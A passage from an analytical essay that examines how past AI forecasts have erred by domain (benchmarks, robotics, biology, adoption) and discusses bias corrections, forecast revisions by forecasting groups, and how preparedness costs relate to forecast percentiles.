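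Prieto therefore compared the 95% confidence intervals for each category's average percentile. The interval for benchmarks didn't overlap with those for computing power or papers, and it overlapped by only two points with the one for economic indicators. Prieto then used a regression to estimate how far each of these three categories' averages was below that of benchmarks. For each category, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large less than 1% of the time. (Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the averages is significant.) The economic forecasts were slightly too high, but chance could explain that.

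Both comparisons treat the questions as independent, which overstates the evidence if one good model raised several scores. Some questions had little to do with AI progress. Those about computing power included the TOP500 list of supercomputers. These machines mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing.

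In the comments, a Metaculus employee asked how much of the pattern might be a statistical accident. Prieto was about 80% confident that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress until then, but thought they had probably learned from it somewhat. The evidence for a pattern in the other categories was less convincing. Prieto attributed the biggest misses on computing power to a jump in chip prices, probably caused by pandemic shortages and cryptocurrency miners. Anyone who lowered later forecasts of computing power because of those misses would have been correcting for a temporary shortage.

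Most of these questions closed before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the sizes of the errors are only of historical interest. The pattern is still a good reason to check each category separately before concluding that forecasters have no bias.

The 2016 survey of AI researchers gives a more direct test of applying a single correction. For AI Impacts, Levermore (2023) judged that the researchers had expected nine of the survey's narrow milestones by early 2023, and that ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for giving every milestone a 50% chance. Moving every forecast sooner by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.29, and moving them later by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.26. A smaller shift might have improved it.

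### Robots

In the same survey, the median forecast for when a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets was about 12 years, or 2028. In April 2026, a self-steering robot called Flash ran the Beijing E-Town half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record is 57:20. At Flash's pace, five kilometres takes just under 12 minutes, which is faster than anyone has run it. The signed error is therefore about +2 years, which is quite accurate for a forecast made ten years earlier.

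Progress came very suddenly, though. Only six robot teams finished the 2025 race, all in more than two and a half hours, and human operators had to guide the robots throughout (China Today, *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*, 2026). In August 2026 a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, beating Usain Bolt's 9.58 (Xinhua, *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing*, 2026). Within days, another run took 8.86 seconds (ABC News, *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*, 2026). Someone who simply extrapolated from the 2025 result would have been badly wrong, even though the ten-year forecast was nearly right.

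Running fast doesn't require much skill with the hands, and most forecasts about manual work are still unresolved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 17 years to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house, 22 to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and 27 to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Navier–Stokes solution met both mathematical goals within about three years of the survey.

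If someone had used the theorem-proving result as a general correction, they would have cut every predicted wait to 3/22 of its length. The 12-year forecast for the robot race would have become less than two years, putting the race in early 2018. That would have been about eight years too early, whereas the original forecast was two years too late.

The wiring forecast could still be wrong. The mathematics questions can be scored now only because the results came early, whereas if a robot first wires a house in 2045, the 17-year forecast will prove too optimistic. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows the size of this effect in 2,018 events on Metaculus. Only 35 of them had happened early on questions whose closing dates were still in the future, yet including those 35 visibly changed how well calibrated the forecasters seemed. Comparisons between fields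 are safer when they use only questions whose deadlines have passed.

### Biology

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies of how well people predict AI's usefulness in biology, and the errors went in opposite directions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the first study, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters. Most participants expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The error affects estimates of danger because the median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3% in general but at 1.5% if AI reached that level.

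The second study tested what people could do with AI's help. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in making a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the results with forecasts from 77 people. The table gives the share of novices who completed all three tasks.

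| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the largest errors, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do without AI. They and the superforecasters both overestimated how much AI would help. Going by the medians, the virologists expected it to add about 10 points, compared with the superforecasters' 8.

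The percentages correspond to four successes with AI and five without, so the trial couldn't have detected a modest benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives a p-value of 0.759, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in four. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 individual steps, though not significantly. Still, the forecasts were clearly too high. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as the superforecasters expected, four or fewer successes would have occurred only about once in 300 trials.

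After seeing the results, most participants lowered their forecasts. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They may well have overcorrected, since four successes with mid-2025 models are weak evidence of what novices could do with much better ones.

A correction for "biology" would average a large underestimate and a large overestimate. It makes more sense to separate tests that AI takes alone from tasks that people do with AI's help.

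### Adoption, productivity and jobs

People have adopted AI somewhat faster than forecasters expected. Todd reports that most members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even the AI 2027 scenario put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at only $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Respondents to the 2025 survey also underestimated revenue, but they overestimated public concern. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by December could turn out too high.

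Forecasts of how much AI would help its users or affect their jobs have been less consistent. Experts greatly overestimated how much time AI would save programmers in METR's first trial. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

More dramatic forecasts about jobs have mostly been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, lists five settled predictions and grades four of them, including Hinton's, as misses. The one success was the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its record can't be used to correct an ordinary survey.

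The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* should provide better data. It contains predictions that 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 skilled forecasters made between October 2025 and February 2026. For now, a forecaster has some reason to raise forecasts of how much people use AI and pay for it, but little reason to raise forecasts of how much it helps them.

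### Do automatic checks explain the errors?

AI improves fastest on tasks it can practise and a computer can check. *Automated Oracle*, by accelxr, applies this idea to forecasting itself, where predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. In 2023 GPT-4 predicted events about as well as an untrained crowd, and a little over two years later the best AI systems were approaching the top 2% of human experts.

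This could explain why forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics and overestimated it in the laboratory. But if forecasters already expect rapid progress on checkable tasks, their forecasts can be accurate or too high. The table compares the explanation with some of the errors discussed above.

| Forecast | Can a computer check success cheaply? | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark, 2022 | Yes | Positive |
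| Altered images, 2022 | Yes | Negative |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), 2025 | Yes | Positive |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming), 2025 | Yes | Negative |
| Millennium Prize problem, 2023 survey | Yes, if the proof is in a formal language | Positive |
| AI companies' revenue, 2025 | No | Positive |
| Share of work tasks that use AI, 2025 | No | Positive |
| Programmers' time savings, 2025 | No | Negative |
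| Novices in the laboratory, 2025 | No | Negative |

These are selected cases, so the number in each group means little. But they rule out the simple pattern that forecasts are too low on checkable tasks and too high on others. Cybench and SWE-bench Verified are the most useful comparison, because the same people forecast both for the same date, and a computer marks both.

The explanation fits particular forecasters better. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to wire a house five years before it proved publishable theorems, roughly as a person might rank the two by difficulty. They apparently gave too little weight to how easily AI could practise mathematics. Someone who had considered this would have had a good reason to move only the theorem forecast earlier. The LEAP experts' low forecasts for mathematics and programming may reflect the same oversight.

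So checkability mainly predicts how fast AI will improve. It predicts a positive error only for forecasters who have neglected it, and any correction based on it should shrink as they take it into account.

### One correction, many corrections, or something in between

Forecasters with records from several domains can apply one correction to all their forecasts, calculate a separate correction for each domain, or use partial pooling. Partial pooling starts with each domain's average error and moves it toward the overall average.

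Betting markets provide much more data than AI forecasts do on whether different kinds of forecast need different corrections. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges where people bet on events. A price of 75 cents should mean a 75% chance, but on Kalshi it meant about 89% for political events and 69% for weather. Because these errors run in opposite directions, applying the same correction to both would make at least one of them worse.

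Separate corrections, however, would partly correct for luck. When Le divided the trades by subject, time remaining and size, roughly half of the variation between groups in how much their prices needed correcting was noise, even with this much data. If half the variation is noise, a reasonable starting point is to set each group's correction halfway between its own estimate and the overall average.

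An invented example shows how partial pooling works when one domain has far more data. Suppose 36 independent benchmark forecasts were 8 points too low on average, and four robotics forecasts were 4 points too high. If individual errors vary by 12 points, chance typically moves the benchmark average by 2 points (12 / √36) and the robotics average by 6 (12 / √4). The shrinkage formula is the same as before, except that it shrinks toward the overall average instead of zero:

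correction = overall average + (domain average − overall average) × τ² / (τ² + v)

The variance of the average, v, is 4 for benchmarks and 36 for robotics, and τ now measures how much the true biases vary between domains. The overall average weights each domain by 1 / (τ² + v), so better-measured domains count for more. If τ is 6, benchmarks get 64% of the weight, and the overall average is +3.7. The benchmark correction is then 3.7 + 4.3 × 0.9, or about +7.6, and the robotics correction is 3.7 − 7.7 × 0.5, or about −0.1.

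| Policy | Benchmark correction | Robotics correction |
|---|---|---|
| One correction for all 40 questions | +6.8 | +6.8 |
| Partial pooling, τ = 2 | +7.0 | +5.0 |
| Partial pooling, τ = 6 | +7.6 | −0.1 |
| Partial pooling, τ = 20 | +7.9 | −3.5 |
| Separate corrections | +8.0 | −4.0 |

The choice of policy barely affects the benchmark correction, but it changes the robotics correction by almost 11 points and reverses its sign, because there are only four robotics results. With τ at 6, a forecaster would leave the robotics forecasts as they are. If 32 more robotics questions resolved with the same average error, the correction would move to about −3.4, close to the domain's own record.

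Two domains aren't enough to estimate τ, so the forecaster has to choose it by judgement. The opposite errors in the two biology studies and in the Metaculus tournament suggest that biases vary a lot between types of AI question, which is a reason to choose a fairly large τ. But 36 benchmark results usually carry much less information than 36 independent ones, which increases v and moves the benchmark correction toward the overall average.

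Forecasters should also sort questions into domains before seeing the errors, ideally by what each question measures, such as AI's test scores, how much people use AI, or how much it helps them. Anyone who sorts the questions afterward can always put the underestimates in one domain and the overestimates in another, and both domains will then seem to need large corrections.

### The date of general AI

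General AI has to match people at everything, so its arrival date depends on the last skill AI masters. Suppose it needed only three skills from the 2023 survey, and treat the researchers' dates as exact. They expected publishable theorems in 2045, a Millennium Prize solution in 2050 and house wiring in 2040, so general AI would arrive in 2050. The mathematics then took only until 2026. That moves the date for general AI to 2040, because wiring is now the slowest skill. An error of 24 years on the hardest mathematics therefore justifies a correction of only ten years to the final date.

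The true correction could be larger, since AI that is good at mathematics and programming might also speed up robotics research. But uncertainty about several skills is a reason for a smaller one. If three skills each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, the chance of having all three by then is 12.5% if they are independent, and 50% if the same breakthrough would deliver all three.

AI researchers' forecasts in 2023 depended greatly on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement. If they describe exactly the same one, the errors in the two forecasts must differ by 69 years, and no single correction can fix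 both.

Some survey respondents also named an occupation they thought would be among the last for AI to master. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56. People who expected AI to master programming or mathematics last have a strong reason to move their dates earlier, but only to the date they expect for the next slowest occupation.

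The right correction for forecasts of general AI therefore depends largely on how the term is defined. If it covers only work done on a computer, the underestimates in mathematics and programming are directly relevant, although AI's weaker progress in judgement could still delay its arrival. If it includes manual work such as wiring houses, the date also depends on skills for which there is still almost no forecasting record.

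## What have forecasting organisations changed?

The groups behind the early AI forecasts have mostly responded to their misses by asking questions more often, collecting better data and rebuilding their models. Adjusting new forecasts to correct for past errors is much rarer. In 2023, Metaculus invited its forecasters to estimate their own bias, and in 2026, Kokotajlo moved one date a month earlier, partly because of how an older forecast was doing. Other deliberate adjustments were larger and shifted forecasts toward slower progress.

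### From one tournament to a standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute collected its 2022 tournament forecasts within five months, then waited years for most of the answers. In June 2025 it launched LEAP, a panel that answers a new set of questions roughly every month and will run until 2028. Some questions resolve within months, so the Institute can identify accurate panelists while they are still on the panel.

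The panel also has many more AI specialists than the tournament did. LEAP began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A bigger group makes the median less noisy but doesn't remove a bias that most members share.

In the first three waves, panelists wrote 1.7 million words explaining their answers. These explanations could help the Institute identify schools of thought and compare their accuracy. Profession seems a poor way to define such schools. Of the Institute's 408 comparisons between professions' forecasts, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20.

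LEAP publishes its panelists' medians without adjusting them for past errors. The Institute does reweight the public's answers so that the sample matches the US population, but this doesn't correct for past errors.

### The scenario question

One of LEAP's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and reduces years of research to days or weeks. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance that it would happen.

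The share of the panel that a panelist expects to choose "rapid" is different from the probability that most of the panel will choose it. Suppose a panelist sees a 60% chance that progress will be so fast that 90% of the panel choose "rapid", and a 40% chance that only 10% will. The panelist's mean forecast of the share is 58%, and the median is 90%. They could reasonably give either answer, but neither equals the 60% chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid".

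Readers pointed this out in November 2025, and within weeks the Institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. People can score that version in 2030. If 60% of the panel choose "rapid", the signed error will be +37 percentage points.

Critics also objected that the slow scenario wasn't slow. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes. The Institute replied that panelists only had to pick the *best* match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that other questions dealt with extreme outcomes. It added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The reply is fair, but someone who expects almost no progress and someone who expects a good deal may both choose "slow", so it is hard to tell from their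 answers how far either underestimates AI.

In spring 2026, LEAP asked a question that avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities. It asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and for the likely year if that happens. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median year of 2050.

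This implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because the date applies to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' 75% point for those cases was 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Someone who missed the condition would put the experts' median about seven years too early.

### How the panel's views shifted

In the same survey, LEAP for the first time repeated a question from its first wave, on how much AI will affect society by 2040. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which was devised by the forecaster Nate Silver and has ten levels. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists divide their probability among the levels, and the table gives the resulting average level.

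| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A panelist who moves 10 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 9 raises their average by 0.2. The comparison covers 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so changes in the panel's membership can't explain the rise. The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank by about half.

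Individual forecasts moved in both directions. About 15% of participants raised theirs by more than one level, while 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Across all the experts, including those who answered only once, the estimated chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity (level 8 or above) rose from 63% to 70%. The estimated chance that it will matter much more than electricity (level 9 or above) rose only from 32% to 35%.

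Nobody can know until 2040 whether this change made the panelists' forecasts more accurate. They might have been reacting to better AI models, or to having underestimated earlier ones. Their short-range forecasts of METR's time horizon, made in the same weeks, were still too low.

### Metaculus asks about its own bias

Twelve days after Prieto published the analysis of Metaculus's AI forecasts in July 2023, a Metaculus employee announced a new question about how much the community would keep underestimating progress on benchmarks.

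The scale works like Prieto's percentiles, but runs from 0 to 1. A well-calibrated community should score around 0.5 on average. A score above 0.5 means AI did better than the community expected, and a score below 0.5 means it did worse. According to the announcement, low scores could occur if people overreacted to Prieto's findings. The employee also told forecasters to revise their benchmark forecasts if the community's answer to the new question was far from 0.5.

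Suppose the community expects a score of 0.65. A forecaster whose median for some benchmark is 60%, with an 80% range of 50% to 70%, would then raise the median to roughly the 65th percentile of the original forecast, or about 63%. This explicitly corrects for bias, though Metaculus let each forecaster decide whether to do it.

If every forecaster made the adjustment, the bias would disappear and the question would resolve near 0.5, so the prediction of 0.65 would be wrong because people had believed it. Anyone answering the question therefore has to predict both the original bias and how many forecasters will correct for it.

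A single resolution of such a question is also weak evidence. With 20 independent benchmarks, a calibrated community's score would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.06 by chance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical difference is about 0.21, so even a score of 0.7 would not be unusual.

### Timelines that moved in both directions

The AI Futures Project has kept the fullest public record of changes to its own forecasts. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, here meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in April 2026.

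| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's 2021 forecast of 2060 included a kind of bias correction. Lifland assumed that people who work on AI and AI safety tend to be those who expect AI soon, and so gave their views less weight. By April 2025, Lifland's median was 29 years earlier. Nobody can score the 2060 forecast yet, but Lifland no longer believes it, and giving those views less weight seems to have helped make it late.

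The reasons for subsequent revisions vary a lot in quality. In July 2025 Lifland moved the date later after the group corrected errors in its model and METR's trial found that AI slowed programmers down. But Lifland can't fully remember the reason for the move from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and thinks it was partly the influence of spending time with people who had shorter timelines. A forecaster who moves for that reason may be learning from better-informed colleagues or just conforming to their views.

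Many other people revised their timelines in the same directions. Wiblin (2026) recalls that short timelines spread in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and that by the end of the year many people's timelines were longer than they had been before those models. The AI Futures Project's decision to lengthen its timelines in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that it was learning independently.

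Several newspapers made the group's revision look bigger than it was. They compared the old *most likely* year with the new *median*, although the old median had been later than the old most likely year. The group responded by publishing both figures for its old and new forecasts.

### How much of a revision was news?

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved up their forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

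New models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had kept to the fast trend in time horizons that began in 2024, which was new evidence about AI. METR had also revised its measurements, which now showed a faster trend, and the group had reanalysed existing results. For these reasons, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one, a judgement based on how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 seemed.

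A simplified calculation separates the two changes. It starts from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026, counts a year of work as 2,000 hours and assumes that the doubling time never changes. (The group's own model lets progress speed up, so its dates are earlier.)

| Doubling time | Wait for a three-year horizon | Wait for a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 66 months | 57 months |
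| 4 months | 48 months | 42 months |

Shortening the doubling time moves the forecast 15 to 18 months earlier, and lowering the required time horizon moves it another six to nine. Most of this revision therefore came from measurements and how the group read them, but perhaps a quarter to a third came from a changed opinion about how long a horizon is required. If one-year horizons turn out not to be enough, more frequent updates from METR won't have prevented that mistake.

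The group also said it would try to publish updates every quarter. A schedule helps because people who revise their forecasts only after exciting news tend to move them in whichever direction the news suggests. Work on other projects delayed the second update of 2026 to mid-August, and the third came in November.

### Three ways to anchor a model

The AI Futures Project's earlier model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Effective compute is hard to measure because, as METR (2025) explains, someone has to decide what "the same performance" means for two models so far apart in capability that no single benchmark suits both.

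Another problem with time horizons is that nobody knows how long they must be for AI to replace programmers. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added two other anchors. One is the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The other, which the group prefers, is coding uplift, or how many times faster software engineers at the leading companies work with AI.

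An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no speed-up, so the simple version of this method extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which is May 2028 if counted from August 2026.

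The inputs to the forecast are uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic employees implied that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time because the newest model was above Anthropic's usual trend and because other researchers thought growth was slower. The surveys also weren't directly comparable, because the first figure came from 30 especially heavy users of Claude Code. The forecast depends just as much on the starting uplift. Starting from 1.2, near the top of METR's estimates from its second trial, the same method gives May 2029.

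All three anchors led to similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the three forecasts aren't independent, because the same people chose the inputs for each and the full model uses the same forecast of growth in effective compute for all three. If that growth slows unexpectedly, all three dates will be too early. The group acknowledges that it might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing inputs for it.

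Kokotajlo used the AI 2027 scenario as a further check. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would produce an automated coder in mid-2027, so Kokotajlo moved the model's date one month earlier. Of the adjustments the group describes, this is the closest to correcting a forecast for its measured past error, though the small change suggests that Kokotajlo gave the check little weight.

### Allowing for unknown mistakes

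The group's forecasters adjust their model's output. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's authors, thought the August version was too confident and made this adjustment partly to allow for unknown errors.

| An automated coder arrives by | Model | Halstead |
|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
| January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% |

Halstead's figures are what someone would get by giving the model an 80% chance of being roughly right and a 20% chance of being badly wrong. If it is badly wrong, suppose the chance of an automated coder is 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Then the overall chance by 2030 is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%, or 60%, and the same calculation for 2035 gives 80%. (Halstead doesn't say that the figures came from such a calculation.)

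The adjustment raises the chance that an automated coder arrives after January 2035 from about 10% to 20%. Past benchmark forecasts would suggest the opposite correction, toward faster progress.

Lifland has made similar adjustments for longer. In April 2025 the group's model forecast a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger system than an automated coder, by December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030. In August 2026 Lifland thought 2030 had held up better, and still added time for unknown errors, though less than before. By November, fast progress at Anthropic had made 2030 look too late. No superhuman coder has arrived yet, so neither judgement can be checked against the outcome.

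Unknown mistakes don't clearly justify a later date. When Lifland adjusted the model's dates for known gaps in January 2026, the date for an automated coder moved about 1.5 years later. The date for full AGI moved about 1.5 years earlier, because the model had ignored how AI could speed up hardware research and the wider economy.

The best argument for moving forecasts later is that the group's mistakes have tended to make its model predict progress that is too fast. The corrections in July 2025 moved dates later. In August 2026 the group removed an approximation that ignored AI's existing contribution to research and would have made the predicted date for the automated coder too early. But the results that surprised the group in 2026 mostly showed AI improving faster than expected. A forecaster could reasonably move dates later to account for errors in the model and earlier to account for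 errors in its inputs, and the two adjustments might roughly cancel.

In August the group also made clear that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group hadn't previously agreed on this assumption. If Halstead saw a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out an automated coder by 2030, the 60% forecast would fall to 45% without the assumption. Anyone who scores these forecasts later will have to check whether the assumption held.

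### Starting figures

Some of the most useful changes are simple. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) listed human scores and the latest AI scores beside its question about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. A middling human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours and a top expert scored 1.22, while the best AI systems scored about 0.6 over many attempts. Respondents could see how far AI was from matching human experts, and their median forecast of 1.1 was almost exactly right.

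One accurate forecast doesn't show that the added information helped, and an outdated revenue figure in the same survey contributed to its least accurate forecast. Current figures are still easy to provide, and they can't make a forecaster who already knew them overcorrect, as a general upward adjustment could.

Epoch AI's review covered the survey's overestimates as well as its underestimates, so forecasters can learn more from it than from a list of famous surprises.

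### Has accuracy improved?

Nobody has yet shown that any of these changes makes AI forecasts more accurate. Timelines can't be scored until the events happen, and LEAP's experts kept underestimating progress in mathematics and programming after joining a panel with regular surveys.

Metaculus's results give a small reason not to assume that more resources improve forecasts. Its later AI tournament offered prize money, but forecasters averaged 0.70 on continuous questions, compared with 1.77 in a smaller series from 2019 and 2020 that used top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. Each extra point on this scale means giving about twice as much probability to the true answer. The earlier group also showed no sign of bias. But its questions may have been easier, and only 11 were continuous, so Prieto's comparison doesn't prove that choosing forecasters works better than paying them.

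In the later tournament, questions with more forecasters weren't predicted more accurately, though nearly all had at least 25. Accuracy also didn't depend on how long before the outcome a question closed. Both results make it less likely that adding forecasters or closing questions nearer the outcome would improve forecasts on its own.

Frequent surveys can also seem to improve forecasts when they don't. A forecast made eight months ahead will usually be closer than one made three years ahead, even if the forecaster has learned nothing, because less can change in eight months. To test whether LEAP has improved on the 2022 tournament, one would have to compare forecasts made equally far ahead, or measure how much more accurate each was than simply extending the trend would have been.

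An experiment would be more convincing. The Institute already tests different question wordings within LEAP, so it could show a random half of the panel their past errors before asking for new forecasts. One survey would show whether this feedback changes people's predictions. Testing whether it makes them more accurate would take longer, because ten questions provide only a few independent outcomes, even if hundreds of panelists answer them.

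## Should plans for early arrival change the forecast?

The harm that advanced AI could do if it arrives before governments are ready doesn't make early arrival any more likely. Some of the pressure to forecast earlier dates comes from concern about this harm, which could be far greater than the harm from preparing too soon, and not from past forecasting errors. Both harms matter when deciding how early to prepare, but a forecast should only aim to be accurate. For example, a town with a 10% chance of flooding next year may be wise to build a wall, but it should still forecast a 10% chance of a flood.

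### When to be ready

Suppose a government wants to be ready for some AI capability. Each year that it is unprepared after the capability arrives costs *a*, and each year that it is prepared before then costs *b*. Let *p* be the probability that the capability will have arrived by the date the government has in mind. Putting that date off by a short time costs *a* × *p* on average, because the AI may already be there, and saves *b* × (1 − *p*), because it may not be. Delay is worthwhile until the two are equal:

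a × p = b × (1 − p), so p = b / (a + b)

If *a* is 9 and *b* is 1, then *p* is 10%, and the government should be ready by the 10th percentile of the forecast. Shops can use the same rule to decide how many newspapers to order when unsold copies are worthless.

Suppose a forecast gives ten equally likely arrival dates for AI: 2029, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2033, 2035, 2037, 2040, 2045 and 2055. The median is 2034 and the 10th percentile is 2029. Suppose also that a government pays 1 unit for each year it is ready before AI arrives and 9 units for each year it is late. If it is ready in 2034, it pays 17.7 units on average, mostly because AI may arrive first. If it is ready in 2029, it pays 7.7 units on average, and no other date does better. Different costs could change the best date without changing the forecast.

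| Cost of a year unprepared | Cost of a year too soon | Be ready when the probability reaches | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 2029 |
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 2031 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2034 |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 2040 |

These are the dates to be ready by, so preparation has to start earlier. If it takes three years to set up an agency that can test AI systems, a government that needs one by 2029 has to begin in 2026.

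The planning date can also change when the median doesn't. If the two earliest dates in the example became 2027 and 2028, the median would still be 2034, but the 10th percentile would be 2027. So someone who doubts that future errors will run in the same direction as past ones can widen the range without moving the median, and still have a good reason to prepare sooner.

Real costs are rarely this simple. A catastrophe might do all its damage on arrival, no matter how long the government would have stayed unprepared. In that case, the government should wait another year only if the damage, multiplied by the chance of arrival in that year, is less than the cost of being prepared for that year. If the damage equals the cost of 20 years of early preparation, the government should be ready before the first year in which that chance reaches 5%. Nobody has measured these costs for AI, and the ratio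 of 9 to 1 is only an illustration.

### Counting caution twice

Suppose the forecaster in the example moves all ten dates two years earlier as a precaution. The published median is now 2032 and the 10th percentile is 2027. The government doesn't know about the change, applies its own ratio of 9 to 1, and gets ready by 2027. Its average cost rises from 7.7 to 9.7, because it pays for two more years of preparation in every case, and AI doesn't arrive during those two years in any of them.

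A forecaster who publishes only the planning date can cause a bigger mistake. A reader who mistakes a planning date of 2029 for the median, and knows that arrival could come five years before the median, will conclude that they should have been ready by 2024.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, explains how such confusion arises. When people are asked only to predict a number, some give the mean of their distribution, some the median and some the most likely value. Others allow for the consequences of different errors and give a percentile without saying which one. A percentile is the best single number when errors have consequences like those in the example, but the forecaster has to say which percentile it is.

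The same confusion can make a track record misleading. Gneiting simulated three forecasters of a volatile asset price. One knew exactly how the prices were generated, another predicted 5 every day, and the third predicted 0.05 every day. The forecaster who always said 0.05 scored best when errors were measured as a percentage of the outcome, and the one who always said 5 scored best when they were measured as a percentage of the forecast.

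If a forecaster cautiously gives the true 10th-percentile date for AI's arrival, that date will be too early nine times in ten. Anyone who scored such dates as medians would wrongly conclude that the forecaster habitually expects AI too soon, and would push the next forecast later unnecessarily.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that nobody should plan around a single date. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years away. Ord uses the term for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. The case for such a wide range is that well-informed people disagree, and many are very unsure themselves.

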